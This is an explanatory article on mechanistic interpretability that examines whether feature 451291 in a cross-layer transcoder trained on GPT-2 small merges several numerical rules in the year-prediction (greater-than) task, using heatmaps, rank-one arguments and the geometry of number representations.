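# Network features that may merge several numerical rules, and how to tell them from clean ones

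## Features, mixed meanings and the year-prediction task

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its weights and the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Researchers usually start by breaking those computed numbers up into units called features, and they hope that each feature stands for one thing, such as even numbers or Polish surnames. But a feature may respond to several unrelated things, or push the network's output in several unrelated directions, and then any explanation that gives it a single label is partly wrong.

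Small numerical tasks are convenient for finding features that mix several rules, because researchers can run every possible input and inspect the effect on every possible answer. In one widely used task, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes a sentence with a year. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a feature of this task, number 451291, and suggests that it might combine several numerical rules because its effects are so uneven. Judging this hypothesis requires knowing what a feature is and how researchers measure its effects.

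### From text to a predicted token

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens: words, or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of just over 50,000. At each token position it keeps a list of 768 numbers, the residual stream. The list begins as a code for the token and its position, and each of the model's twelve layers then adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two additions in this form:

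h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

"Attn" stands for the layer's attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has twelve per layer. "MLP" stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Both only add to the stream, so its final state is a sum, and a researcher can examine what any one component added.

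The MLP itself has one hidden layer:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. These hidden units are called neurons, and each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them. A neuron's input weights (a row of W₁) determine its activation, a number that measures how strongly it fires. Its output weights (a column of W₂) form a fixed vector, which the network multiplies by the activation and adds to the stream.

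After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with each token's vector in the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, or raw score, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a component affects them only if it raises some logits relative to others.

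### Why neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, which makes the neuron a less natural unit of analysis than it seems. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour for both. The second condition matters because a neuron could activate strongly for two concepts but affect the model's behaviour for only one.

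The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly so. If most concepts are absent from most texts, a network can give each concept its own nearly separate direction, with a little interference on the rare occasions when two concepts appear together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) write in *Circuit Tracing* that the network must then "smear" its concepts across many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts.

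A recent paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), complicates this account somewhat. It tested neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which are newer than GPT-2 and have a different type of MLP. When the tests used only the inputs that activated a neuron most, neurons seemed about as close to having a single meaning as the learned features meant to replace them. When the tests sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably. So a researcher who reads only a unit's strongest examples can miss other meanings that appear at weaker activations.

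### Dictionaries of features

The standard remedy is a sparse dictionary: a second, much wider network that researchers train to rewrite the first one's internal state using only a few active units at a time. The common types share two formulas. An encoder turns an input x into a long list of activations z, and a decoder turns z into an output ŷ:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature is one entry of z. Its activation is ReLU(e · x + b), where e is its encoder vector and b is its bias, and it adds its decoder vector d to the output in proportion to that activation. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which is how most features end up at exactly zero on most inputs. Some dictionaries use JumpReLU, which also zeroes positive values below a threshold.

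Dictionaries differ in what ŷ has to match. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the target is the input itself, so the features describe what the model represents at one place. In a transcoder, x is what an MLP takes in and the target is what that MLP puts out, so the features stand in for the MLP's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

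‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ · (sum of all activations)

where the first term penalises bad imitation and the second penalises having much switched on at once. The attraction of a transcoder is that connections between features become simple. A feature's direct effect on a later feature at the same position is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. That dot product, the virtual weight, depends on the weights alone and is the same for every input.

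A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea over the whole depth of the model. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder for each destination. The reconstruction at layer 3, for instance, is

ŷ(3) = W(1→3) z(1) + W(2→3) z(2) + W(3→3) z(3)

plus, in some versions, a bias. The motive is economy. As Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, explain, similar features often turn up at several layers in ordinary transcoders, and a CLT can cover them with one.

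The training loss rewards accuracy and sparsity but doesn't measure meaning. Researchers hope that units with one meaning each will emerge as a by-product, and often something like that does happen. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from the model Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. But they judged each feature by the texts that activated it most, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's neurons also looked good on such texts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) raises the deeper difficulty that nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check whether a dictionary has found them or has produced artefacts of its own reconstruction.

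### The year task and its circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences, for example "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and recorded which two-digit token it predicted next. A sensible continuation is any number above 32. They varied the noun (120 of them, all things that can have a duration), the century and the two-digit start year, which they wrote YY. To score the model they used the probability difference:

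(total probability of years above YY) − (total probability of years up to and including YY)

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered 99 would score even higher, so a second measure subtracts the probability of the year just before YY from that of the year just after it. The result was 6.0%, which is small but is evidence of a real step at the start year. The model's probabilities also dropped off 15 to 20 years after YY, perhaps because wars and pilgrimages in its training text seldom last longer.

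GPT-2's tokeniser limits which years make a fair test. It keeps frequent strings whole and splits rarer ones, so 1732 becomes "17" and "32", but 1700 is a single token, as are other multiples of 100 and the years of the twentieth century. In ordinary text, the token "00" therefore never follows "17" as part of a year, and a low score for it would reflect the tokeniser, not the model's ability to compare numbers. Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer. Dunefsky and colleagues, however, ran all 100 prompts from 1700 to 1799, even though the prompt for 1700 contains no separate "00" token.

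Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 responsible. They replaced one component's output along a chosen path with its output for a start year ending in 01, then measured how far the probability difference fell. In the circuit they found, a few attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and write it into the residual stream at the final position. MLPs 8 to 11 then make the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of years above YY, MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first fifty years after YY, and MLP 8 acts mainly through the later MLPs. No single neuron in MLP 10 computes greater-than, but the summed outputs of its ten most important neurons approximate it.

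Hanna and colleagues tested this circuit by giving it the real start year and giving the rest of the model the 01 version. The probability difference was still 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original performance. When they reversed the roles, it dropped to −36.6%. These results are good evidence for the circuit's broad outline but weaker evidence for its details, because *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that scores of this kind can rank a worse circuit above a better one of the same size. It is also unclear whether the MLPs hold a general rule. Given a sentence in which the war *ended* in 17YY and started in 17-something, GPT-2 used the same circuit and wrongly predicted later years. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. If it is closer to memorisation, features that handle irregular groups of years would be less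 surprising.

Researchers still use the task, although the model is no longer at the frontier. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses it to test a new circuit-discovery method, one of several that search for the smallest set of heads and MLPs able to reproduce a behaviour over a whole dataset. Other researchers trace features on one prompt at a time, mostly with the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, in which the nodes are active features and the edges are their direct effects on one another. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published another such library, and the website Neuronpedia lets people make graphs without writing code. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen report that more than 7,000 graphs have been made there,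 in a joint report by researchers from five organisations that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce. In the report's comparisons on GPT-2, CLTs generally did better than single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically so.

CLTs take a lot of compute to train. Draye and colleagues, whose CLT-Forge library addresses this problem, count the Goodfire study among the few published applications. Some researchers have gone back to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski credit *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) with showing that, in some settings, circuits built from raw neurons can be as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features.

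### How to read a year heatmap

Once a feature is known to matter for the task, the obvious thing to measure is which years it favours. Logit attribution does this by taking the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream and computing its dot product with the unembedding vector of each candidate year. A neuron adds one vector. A CLT feature adds one at its own layer and one at each later layer, and Goodfire's researchers simply summed them. For a feature with activation a on a given prompt, and decoder vectors that sum to D, the attribution to year t is

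a × (D · u_t)

where u_t is the unembedding vector of t. The activation changes with the prompt. The values of D · u_t do not, and together they make up the feature's output profile, a fixed list of how much it raises or lowers each year when it fires.

Hanna and colleagues displayed these numbers as a grid, and Goodfire did the same. Each row is a start year, and each column is a predicted year. The colour of a cell shows the attribution, with blue where the unit raises the predicted year's logit and red where it lowers it. Suppose a feature's output profile has the value +0.5 for 62 and −0.3 for 08. If the feature's activation is 4 when the war starts in 1741, row 41 shows +2.0 in column 62 and −1.2 in column 08. If its activation is 0 when the war starts in 1725, row 25 is blank. A blank row therefore usually means that the feature was off for that start year, and a blank column means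 that its output vector does not affect that predicted year.

Some neurons from MLP 10 show how varied the grids can be. The fourth most important neuron in Hanna and colleagues' ranking raises late years whatever the start year, which gives vertical bands of colour. The tenth lowers all predicted years, but only for about the last ten start years, when few correct answers remain. The third contributes nothing for start years from around 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest, so blank rows had appeared on this task before anyone trained a dictionary on it.

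The grids show only a unit's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. They also skip layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding. Hanna and colleagues checked whether this omission misled them by measuring direct effects with path patching instead, and found the same patterns at different magnitudes. For their neurons, then, a heatmap's pattern is more reliable than its scale. Goodfire's researchers caution that the technique may not work as well for CLTs, because each CLT feature contributes several vectors.

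### Clean and composite features

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, so a feature that mixes unrelated concepts is nearly a contradiction. Practitioners also use the word more loosely, for any unit of a trained dictionary, whatever it represents. Sorting features into clean and composite ones makes sense only under this looser definition.

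A clean feature meets two requirements. The inputs on which its activation is above zero, called its active set, share one describable condition, and its effects on the output form one related set. The condition may be complicated. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues found a GPT-2 small feature that fires on semicolons inside bracketed citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Describing this condition involves a bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, but they all belong to a single situation, so the feature meets the first requirement. It would fail that requirement if it also fired, for no shared reason, on the names of rivers.

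A composite feature fails at least one of the requirements, and which one it fails determines where the evidence appears. Its triggers may be unrelated. For example, a feature might fire both for wars starting in the 1740s and for recipes that mention butter, and in both cases raise the numbers 50 through 99. The active set would show both triggers, but a grid of year prompts would miss the recipes. A feature's outputs may also be unrelated, as when it fires only for wars that start in the 1740s but raises 07, 31 and 88 and not the numbers near them. Unrelated outputs appear in the output profile, which a researcher can compute from the weights without running any prompts.

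Both definitions use the words "describable" and "related", and what counts as either depends on who is describing. Even numbers are scattered along the number line, so someone who looks only at size would miss that they form one set, defined by parity. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may use concepts for which people have no name. Whether a feature counts as "composite" therefore always depends on which conditions somebody has thought to try, and an untidy heatmap may come from a single rule that nobody has guessed yet.

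## What the heatmaps of GPT-2's year features show

Feature 451291 is one of nine features that Max Loeffler and other researchers at Goodfire chose to discuss in their study of the year task. The study came out on June 11, 2025, according to Goodfire's research index, about eleven weeks after Ameisen and colleagues published their circuit-tracing method. Loeffler's team wanted to know whether a CLT would recover a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. They weren't looking for composite features, and they suggest that 451291 might be one in only a single sentence of their commentary.

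### How the team chose and measured features

The team trained their CLT on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The CLT has 64 features for each of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, or 49,152 per layer and 589,824 across all twelve layers. About 79 of them are active on an average token. The team used plain ReLU instead of JumpReLU, so even very weak activations remain.

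The CLT has a token accuracy of 59%. The Goodfire team don't define this measure, but it presumably means that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same 59% of the time when the CLT's reconstructions replace every MLP's output. They describe the figure as consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, whose largest CLT for an 18-layer model matched the original on 50% of prompts. The comparison is loose, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that their model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Neither figure is specific to years. Barez and colleagues write that CLTs imitate models less faithfully on arithmetic than on factual recall, and they recommend measuring fidelity on the task being studied, which the Goodfire team don't report for the year task.

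This problem affects the heatmaps less than you might expect from the 59%. The team made them with a local replacement model, which adds the CLT's errors back in at every layer so that everything downstream matches GPT-2 on that prompt. Each feature's activation is therefore computed from GPT-2's real residual stream. But the decoder vectors only approximate what the MLPs write, and the remaining error may contain part of the year computation. A CLT may also describe the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a toy network with a known circuit of several steps, which the CLT represented as a sum of single steps. So a rule that a feature seems to follow could come from the CLT's training rather than from how GPT-2 works.

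To choose features, the team built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They took the ten tokens with the highest logits and, for each, the 16 features with the strongest direct effects. They considered only features at the final position, because those write directly to the prediction. This gave 160 entries, with some features appearing for more than one token. They then selected nine features by hand for having "particularly clear or interesting interpretations".

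They then ran the same sentence with about 100 different start years and recorded each feature's activation every time. The attribution to a predicted year t is a × (D · u_t), as before, and the sum D runs over the feature's own layer ℓ and every later one. With the layers numbered from 0 to 11,

D = d_ℓ + d_(ℓ+1) + … + d₁₁

where dᵢ is the decoder vector that writes to layer i. Ameisen and colleagues add up decoder vectors in the same way when they compute virtual weights between CLT features, so the sum is a natural choice.

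The number of vectors in the sum depends on the feature's layer. The team give a layer for only one of the nine features, placing 425104 in layer 8. This fits consecutive numbering across layers, which would put features 393,216 to 442,367 in layer 8. If that numbering is right, 451291 reads at layer 9, and its D is d₉ + d₁₀ + d₁₁. The MLPs of those three layers make the comparison in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found. The feature's heatmap would then be the sum of three heatmaps, one per decoder vector. If d₉ raised all the years above some point and d₁₁ raised a few scattered ones, the published heatmap would show only the combined effect.

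### The uneven pattern of feature 451291

Feature 451291 mostly raises large predicted years, particularly those above 39, but for some start years its whole row is zero. It also departs from this trend in small areas, raising predicted years around 4 and 12, well below its main range, and lowering years around 72 and 80, which lie inside it.

The team guessed that the feature "could represent" something more sophisticated than a comparison. They suggested that it might be "encoding multiple conditional rules" or working as "a composite of several specialized numerical detectors", and did not choose between the two. In the first case, the feature would follow several if-then rules, such as raising one group of years after a start in the 1720s and another group after a start in the 1760s. In the second, it would be several number detectors that share one unit.

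The pockets can't be if-then rules of that kind, because a feature's activation only scales a fixed output profile. Whenever 451291 is active, it raises 4 and 12 together with the years above 39, whatever the start year. Any conditional behaviour has to come from the activation, which determines which rows are blank and how strong the others are. The commentary doesn't list the blank start years or discuss whether they share a property, such as a last digit. The only start year we can rule out as blank is 11, because the team chose features for their effects on the 1711 prompt and an inactive feature has no effects.

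The pockets themselves are still unexplained. The two that the feature raises are about eight years apart, and so are the two that it lowers. This spacing might reflect a repeating code for numbers inside GPT-2, or it might be a coincidence, since there are only four pockets and their positions are approximate.

The team also looked at the ordinary texts that activate 451291 most strongly. Many of them also activate 425104, a feature that responds to later years in passages full of dates. In these texts, 451291 is active just before a larger number in a sequence but, unlike 425104, is not reliably active before the largest. Its strongest examples therefore seem to share one loose condition. This is only weak evidence against the composite reading, because a second trigger with weaker activations would not appear among the top examples.

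### The other eight features

The table follows the team's descriptions of all nine features, with the year prompts first and ordinary text last. "Not described" means the team's commentary doesn't cover the point.

| Feature | Start years with an effect | Predicted years it raises | Predicted years it lowers | Where it is most active in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | No clear dependence | Above about 12, most strongly above 60 | Up to about 12 | Before later years in passages full of dates |
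| 407684 | No clear dependence | Above about 15 | Below about 15, strongly | Before the largest number in a sequence, including prices and percentages |
| **451291** | Some years blank | Mainly above 39; also around 4 and 12 | Around 72 and 80 | Before larger numbers in a sequence, but not always the largest |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 only | About 10 to 30 | Above about 30 | Before larger numbers |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 | Not described | Before numbers under 30, as in timestamps and dates |
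| 402486 | Under 27 only | The same low range | Larger years | Before numbers under 31, as in citations and legal documents |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years | Odd years | Before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons" |
| 456115 | Not described | Years ending in 0 or 5 | Years ending in 1, 4, 6 or 9 | Near the token "5", often on punctuation, but not consistently |
| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 | Not described | Before "2", as in numbered lists |

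Features 425104 and 407684 push towards large years after almost any start year, so they sometimes push the wrong way. For example, 425104 raises 62 even when the war starts in 1790. Such errors don't count heavily against the features, because in Hanna and colleagues' circuit, too, the comparison emerges only from the sum of many neurons. The Goodfire team don't show a heatmap for the sum of their features, so we can't tell whether other features correct 425104 in late rows, or whether the pockets of 451291 remain once its neighbours' effects are added. They also didn't group very similar features by hand and treat each group as a unit, as Ameisen and colleagues do. Features 451291 and 425104 share so many of the texts that activate them most strongly that they might well have ended up in the same group.

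The narrower features are all active for the start year 11 because of how they were selected. The range from 6 to 14 contains 11, as does the range below 27, and 11 is odd and ends in 1. A feature that was active only for wars starting in the 1770s would have had no effect on the 1711 prompt, so it could not have entered the pool. The team suspect that many features like 461858 exist for other start years, which would be easy to check with a graph for, say, 1774. If they are right, GPT-2's CLT has many small features that each cover a few start years. A broader feature like 451291 might then contribute little in years that the small ones already cover, and its row could be blank there for that reason alone.

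Features 456115 and 475549 are useful comparisons for 451291 because their effects are also scattered, but each follows a simple rule. Feature 456115 raises multiples of five and lowers their immediate neighbours. This produces twenty separate spikes with dips beside them, which someone who wasn't thinking of last digits might mistake for a bundle of twenty detectors. Feature 475549 is scattered on the input side, where it is mostly blank and its active rows are ten years apart. Scattered columns and blank rows are therefore not unusual among these nine features, but nobody has proposed a simple rule for the gaps and pockets in 451291.

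Feature 402486 is also odd, because it favours small years in a task that calls for larger ones. The team describe it as a sort of inverse greater-than, but note that it might simply detect contexts where small numbers are likely. The second reading seems better. A limit of 31 in ordinary text would fit days of the month, and a feature for those could become active after "11" even if it had nothing to do with comparing years. Feature 402486 ranked 14th of 137 features by influence on the prediction, so a high rank in the graph does not show that a feature helps with the task.

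A tidy heatmap can also mislead. On the year prompts, feature 399423 promotes even years after odd ones, but in ordinary text it is most active before words like "cons" in "pros and cons" or "wrong" in "right or wrong". The team interprets both behaviors as forms of one abstract idea, that something opposite or contrasting should come next. This is possible, and it would make 399423 a clean feature with an unusually general condition.

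There is some reason to doubt this, however, because nothing about a war that began in 1711 makes an even end year more fitting than an odd one. Opposition would apply equally to even start years, where it should favor odd end years. The feature can't favor those, because its fixed profile raises even numbers whenever it is active, and the team report the effect only for odd start years. An equally good description is that 399423 has two unrelated triggers, one for odd numbers and one for contrasting pairs. It would then be a composite feature by the definition used for 451291, and arguably a stronger candidate than that feature. The year heatmap alone would not have revealed this possibility, since it contains no sentences about pros and cons.

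### Where heatmaps and texts disagree

The team found such mismatches for many features and discusses two at length. In ordinary text, feature 425104 responds to the largest year in a sequence, which suggests that it depends on the other years, yet its heatmap barely changes with the start year. Conversely, the heatmap of feature 349410 is blank except for the start year 11, but in ordinary text the feature is active before all sorts of numbers under 30.

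They say the reason is unclear and offer two possibilities. Logit attribution measures each feature in isolation and so misses its interactions with other features, whereas the top texts come from the full model. The technique also may not suit CLT features, which write several vectors each.

Neither idea explains 349410 very well. Both concern a feature's effect on the output, but a blank row comes from the feature's activation, which the team recorded during a normal run with all the other features present. If the activation is zero, the attribution is zero however it is calculated.

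A simpler explanation for both cases is that the heatmaps and the texts sample different inputs, so a narrow heatmap doesn't contradict varied texts. The heatmap rows all come from one sentence with only the start year changed. Feature 349410 may require a number near 11 in a sentence about wars and something quite different in a timestamp. It is a composite feature if those conditions are unrelated, but not if they have something in common that no one has identified.

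Feature 425104 may detect places where a later year is about to appear. Every prompt in the heatmap ends at such a place, because a war that lasted from 17YY to 17-something must end after it began. If so, the feature should be active in every row, and since its output profile is fixed, the rows should look much alike, as they do. The heatmap would then look independent of the input because all its inputs meet the same condition, and a difference could appear only if some prompts were sentences where an *earlier* year comes next.

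This is also relevant to feature 451291. Its top texts also involve a larger number that comes later, a condition every prompt satisfies, yet some of its rows are blank. Either its real condition is narrower than the texts suggest, or its value before ReLU is slightly negative for certain start years. In the second case, ReLU would turn that value into an exact zero, so a row could be blank without any rule that singles out its year. The values before ReLU would help settle this, but the team published only the attributions.

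Their other worry, about the technique itself, matters more for the size and direction of the effects in the active rows. The Goodfire team report no path-patching check like the one Hanna and colleagues ran on their neuron heatmaps. The pockets of 451291 therefore show the feature's direct effect on the logits, according to the CLT. GPT-2's later layers might still strengthen or cancel that effect.

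### Limits of the study, and what came after it

Overall, the team found their features "somewhat less clean" than Hanna and colleagues' neurons. Some had no obvious connection to the task, and others looked like special-case lookups. The team acknowledge that selecting features from one prompt may have affected their results, and that averaging over several prompts might remove the distracting features and leave something closer to the earlier circuit.

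The untidiness that the Goodfire team saw may be due more to how they selected features than to how CLTs represent numbers. Hanna and colleagues ranked the neurons of MLP 10 by path patching over many start years, so a neuron that mattered only for 1711 would have scored close to zero. A graph for 1711 has the opposite bias, because a feature for that one year can rank near the top. In the joint report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen call such graphs "execution traces", meaning that they record one run of a computation and don't directly describe the general procedure.

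The nine features were also hand-picked because they looked clear or interesting, which biases the sample, so they can't show how common any pattern is. It would help to know whether blank rows and stray pockets turn up in five of the features in the pool or in fifty. If they turn up in fifty, 451291 is an ordinary CLT feature and its unevenness needs no special explanation.

The prompts are also narrow, because all of them concern a war in the eighteenth century, whereas Hanna and colleagues varied both the century and the noun. A blank row for 451291 means only that the feature was off for one sentence. It might be active for the same two digits in a sentence about the seventeenth century or about a pilgrimage. The team suggests studying how the noun affects the prediction, since things that last longer should lead to later years.

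The Goodfire team published no test of the composite reading with their study. Ameisen and colleagues had checked their own graphs by changing feature activations and measuring the effect on the model's output, but the Goodfire team report no such experiments on any of the nine features. They also did not try to split feature 451291 into parts or look at its activation on ordinary text beyond the strongest examples.

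No one seems to have run such a test since. Goodfire's research index lists several later studies, up to June 2026, on numbers and geometry inside networks, but none appears from its title to revisit these features. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still counted only three applications of CLTs: the greater-than study, the joint report, and a study of how models represent several languages.

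To test the original feature, a researcher needs the weights of Goodfire's CLT. The library that Draye and colleagues released in March 2026 can train a new CLT on GPT-2, and in their evaluation its CLT performed about as well as earlier ones, including Goodfire's. But a new CLT would have its own features, and feature 451291 in it would not be the same one. Without Goodfire's weights, the nearest substitute is to train several new CLTs and look for a feature with the same gaps and pockets.

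## What one feature can compute, and what it cannot

Even without Goodfire's weights, a researcher can rule out some versions of the composite reading, because every feature in a CLT follows the same short formula. This formula tightly restricts how a feature can affect the output but restricts which inputs can activate it much less.

### One activation times one profile

Write a(s) for a feature's activation after start year s and p(t) for its output profile at predicted year t. A cell of the year heatmap is then

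A(s, t) = a(s) × p(t)

Such a table is an outer product. It has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. For example, suppose that a feature has activations of 2, 0 and 1 after the start years 11, 40 and 75, and that its output profile is +0.5 at 12, +0.3 at 50 and −0.4 at 80. Its heatmap then contains these cells:

| Start year | Activation | Effect on 12 | Effect on 50 | Effect on 80 |
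|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

The row for 75 is exactly half the row for 11. No choice of activations could make a single cell zero without making its whole row or column zero, because each cell is the product of one factor shared by its row and another shared by its column. A column also can't be blue in one row and red in another, because ReLU activations are never negative.

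A CLT feature's heatmap also has rank one, because the same activation multiplies all its decoder vectors. The rank-one structure explains the "columnar structure" that the Goodfire team mention as a similarity between their heatmaps and the neurons' heatmaps. Any unit with a fixed output vector tends to produce columns, so the similarity is not evidence that features and neurons handle years in the same way.

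The argument is older than CLTs. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that a neuron's output vector ranks the tokens in the same order whatever the neuron's activation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's effect into a "static score" for each token (p here) and a "dynamic coefficient" for each input (a here). Hanna and colleagues then used the argument to explain why no single neuron computes greater-than. The correct pattern of effects changes shape with the start year, but a neuron can only rescale a fixed pattern.

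A single unit that raised each year's score a little more than the previous year's would favour every correct answer over every wrong one, whatever the start year. But it couldn't move the step between wrong and right answers as the start year changes. An ideal table would have 1 wherever the predicted year is later than the start year and 0 everywhere else. For start years 02 to 98, this table has 97 rows, none of which is a linear combination of the others, so reproducing it exactly takes 97 units.

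A rough copy needs far fewer units. In the best case, ten could reproduce the ideal table with a squared error of about 2%. This makes it less surprising that Hanna and colleagues got an imperfect greater-than by summing ten neurons of MLP 10. They had patched each of its 3,072 neurons in turn and found that most hardly affected the task. Sums of the top 100 or 200 neurons came closer to the pattern of the whole MLP, with a consistent jump just after the start year.

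### Two rules need two features

Suppose that, of the years 12 and 80, GPT-2 should raise only 12 after the start year 11 and only 80 after the start year 75. If each increase has size 1 and each row lists the effects on 12 and 80 in that order, the row for 11 is (1, 0) and the row for 75 is (0, 1).

One feature can't produce these rows. The first rule requires a(11) and p(12) to be positive, and the second requires a(75) and p(80) to be positive. But then a(11) × p(80) is positive too, so the feature also raises 80 after 11. The table has rank two, so it needs two features.

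One feature per rule is the obvious solution, but other combinations can produce the same output. Feature A could fire with activation 1 after both start years and raise 80 by 1. Feature B could fire only after 11, raising 12 by 1 and lowering 80 by 1. After 11, their effects on 12 and 80 add up to (1, 0), and after 75 only A is active and gives (0, 1). Viewed alone, A seems to make a mistake after 11, and B seems to combine two unrelated effects. An odd heatmap may therefore belong to a feature that makes sense only together with its neighbours, and the heatmap alone would not show this.

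### One side of a hyperplane

A ReLU feature is active wherever e · x + b is above zero. The points where this sum equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space it divides. The feature is active only on one side of this boundary, so if it is active at two points, it is also active everywhere on the straight line between them.

Ameisen and colleagues derived a related limit, the "parallelogram constraint", while studying addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. Suppose that a feature's input is the sum of a contribution from the first number and a contribution from the second. Let x and z be two possible first contributions, let y and w be two possible second ones, and let h be the feature's value before ReLU. Then

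h(x + y) + h(z + w) = h(x + w) + h(z + y)

because each side contains the effect of every contribution once and the bias twice. If the feature is active on x + y and on z + w, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active on x + w or on z + y.

One example is a feature meant to detect sums of 5. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. A general "sum = 5" feature is therefore impossible in one step. An earlier step must combine the two numbers, as lookup-table features do in Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT.

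The same reasoning applies to some composite features, such as one that fires for wars starting in the 1740s and for recipes that mention butter. If the kind of text (war or recipe) and the detail (1740s or butter) contribute to the feature's input separately, it must also fire for war texts that mention butter, recipes that mention the 1740s, or both. If it fires for neither, an earlier layer has combined the kind of text with the detail. A researcher can check this with a handful of prompts.

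Layer normalisation can, in principle, be that earlier step. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) shows that normalisation, with only linear maps around it, can solve XOR, the textbook pattern that no single hyperplane can separate. The "sum = 5" example has the same structure, with two diagonally opposite pairs to accept and the other two to reject. The parallelogram constraint is therefore guaranteed only if the contributions still add up when they reach the feature.

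### What a blank row implies about the code for years

Only the start year varies in the year heatmaps, so the active set depends on how GPT-2 arranges start years in its internal space. The simplest arrangement is a straight line, in which year s has the code c + s·v for some fixed vectors c and v. A feature's value before ReLU is then

(e · c + b) + s (e · v)

which rises steadily with s, falls steadily or stays constant. It crosses zero at most once. Unless the feature is always on or always off, its active set must be all the years above a threshold or all the years below one.

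In Goodfire's study, the feature active only for start years under 27 fits this description. The features active only for years 6 to 14, only for 11, or only for odd years don't. Either the code that reaches them must be curved, or earlier nonlinear steps must already have singled out these years.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. The model needs this count to determine when to break the line. Its average internal states for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation. A linear probe, which reads off a quantity as a weighted sum, still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so high probe accuracy does not establish that a representation is a straight line. The features that respond to the count were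 active over bounded ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. A straight line would have worked poorly, because fitting 150 distinguishable points on one line requires either very large values or very small gaps.

GPT-2 also shows some evidence of a curve. Hanna and colleagues projected the inputs of MLPs 8 to 11 onto their two directions of greatest variation and found the start years arranged clockwise in order. Removing these directions hardly changed the model's performance, however, so the curve can't be the only usable code for the year. They also found that the attention heads that carry the start year forward raise that year's token above every other token in the vocabulary. A feature that fires only for 11 might be reading this signal instead of a position on a curve.

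Normalisation also adds some curvature. As Gurnee and colleagues note, a straight ray projected onto a sphere covers at most half a circle. A flat boundary can cross such an arc twice, so a feature that takes normalised inputs could be active over a single range even if the original code was straight. The table shows how more activation patterns become possible as the code becomes richer. In every case a feature can also be active for all years or for none.

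| How the start years are arranged | Start years for which one feature can be active |
|---|---|
| On a straight line | All years above a threshold, or all years below it |
| On an arc of a circle | The same, or a single range, or everything outside a single range |
| On a circle that repeats every ten years | The same run of last digits in every decade |
| In an independent direction for each year | Any set of years |

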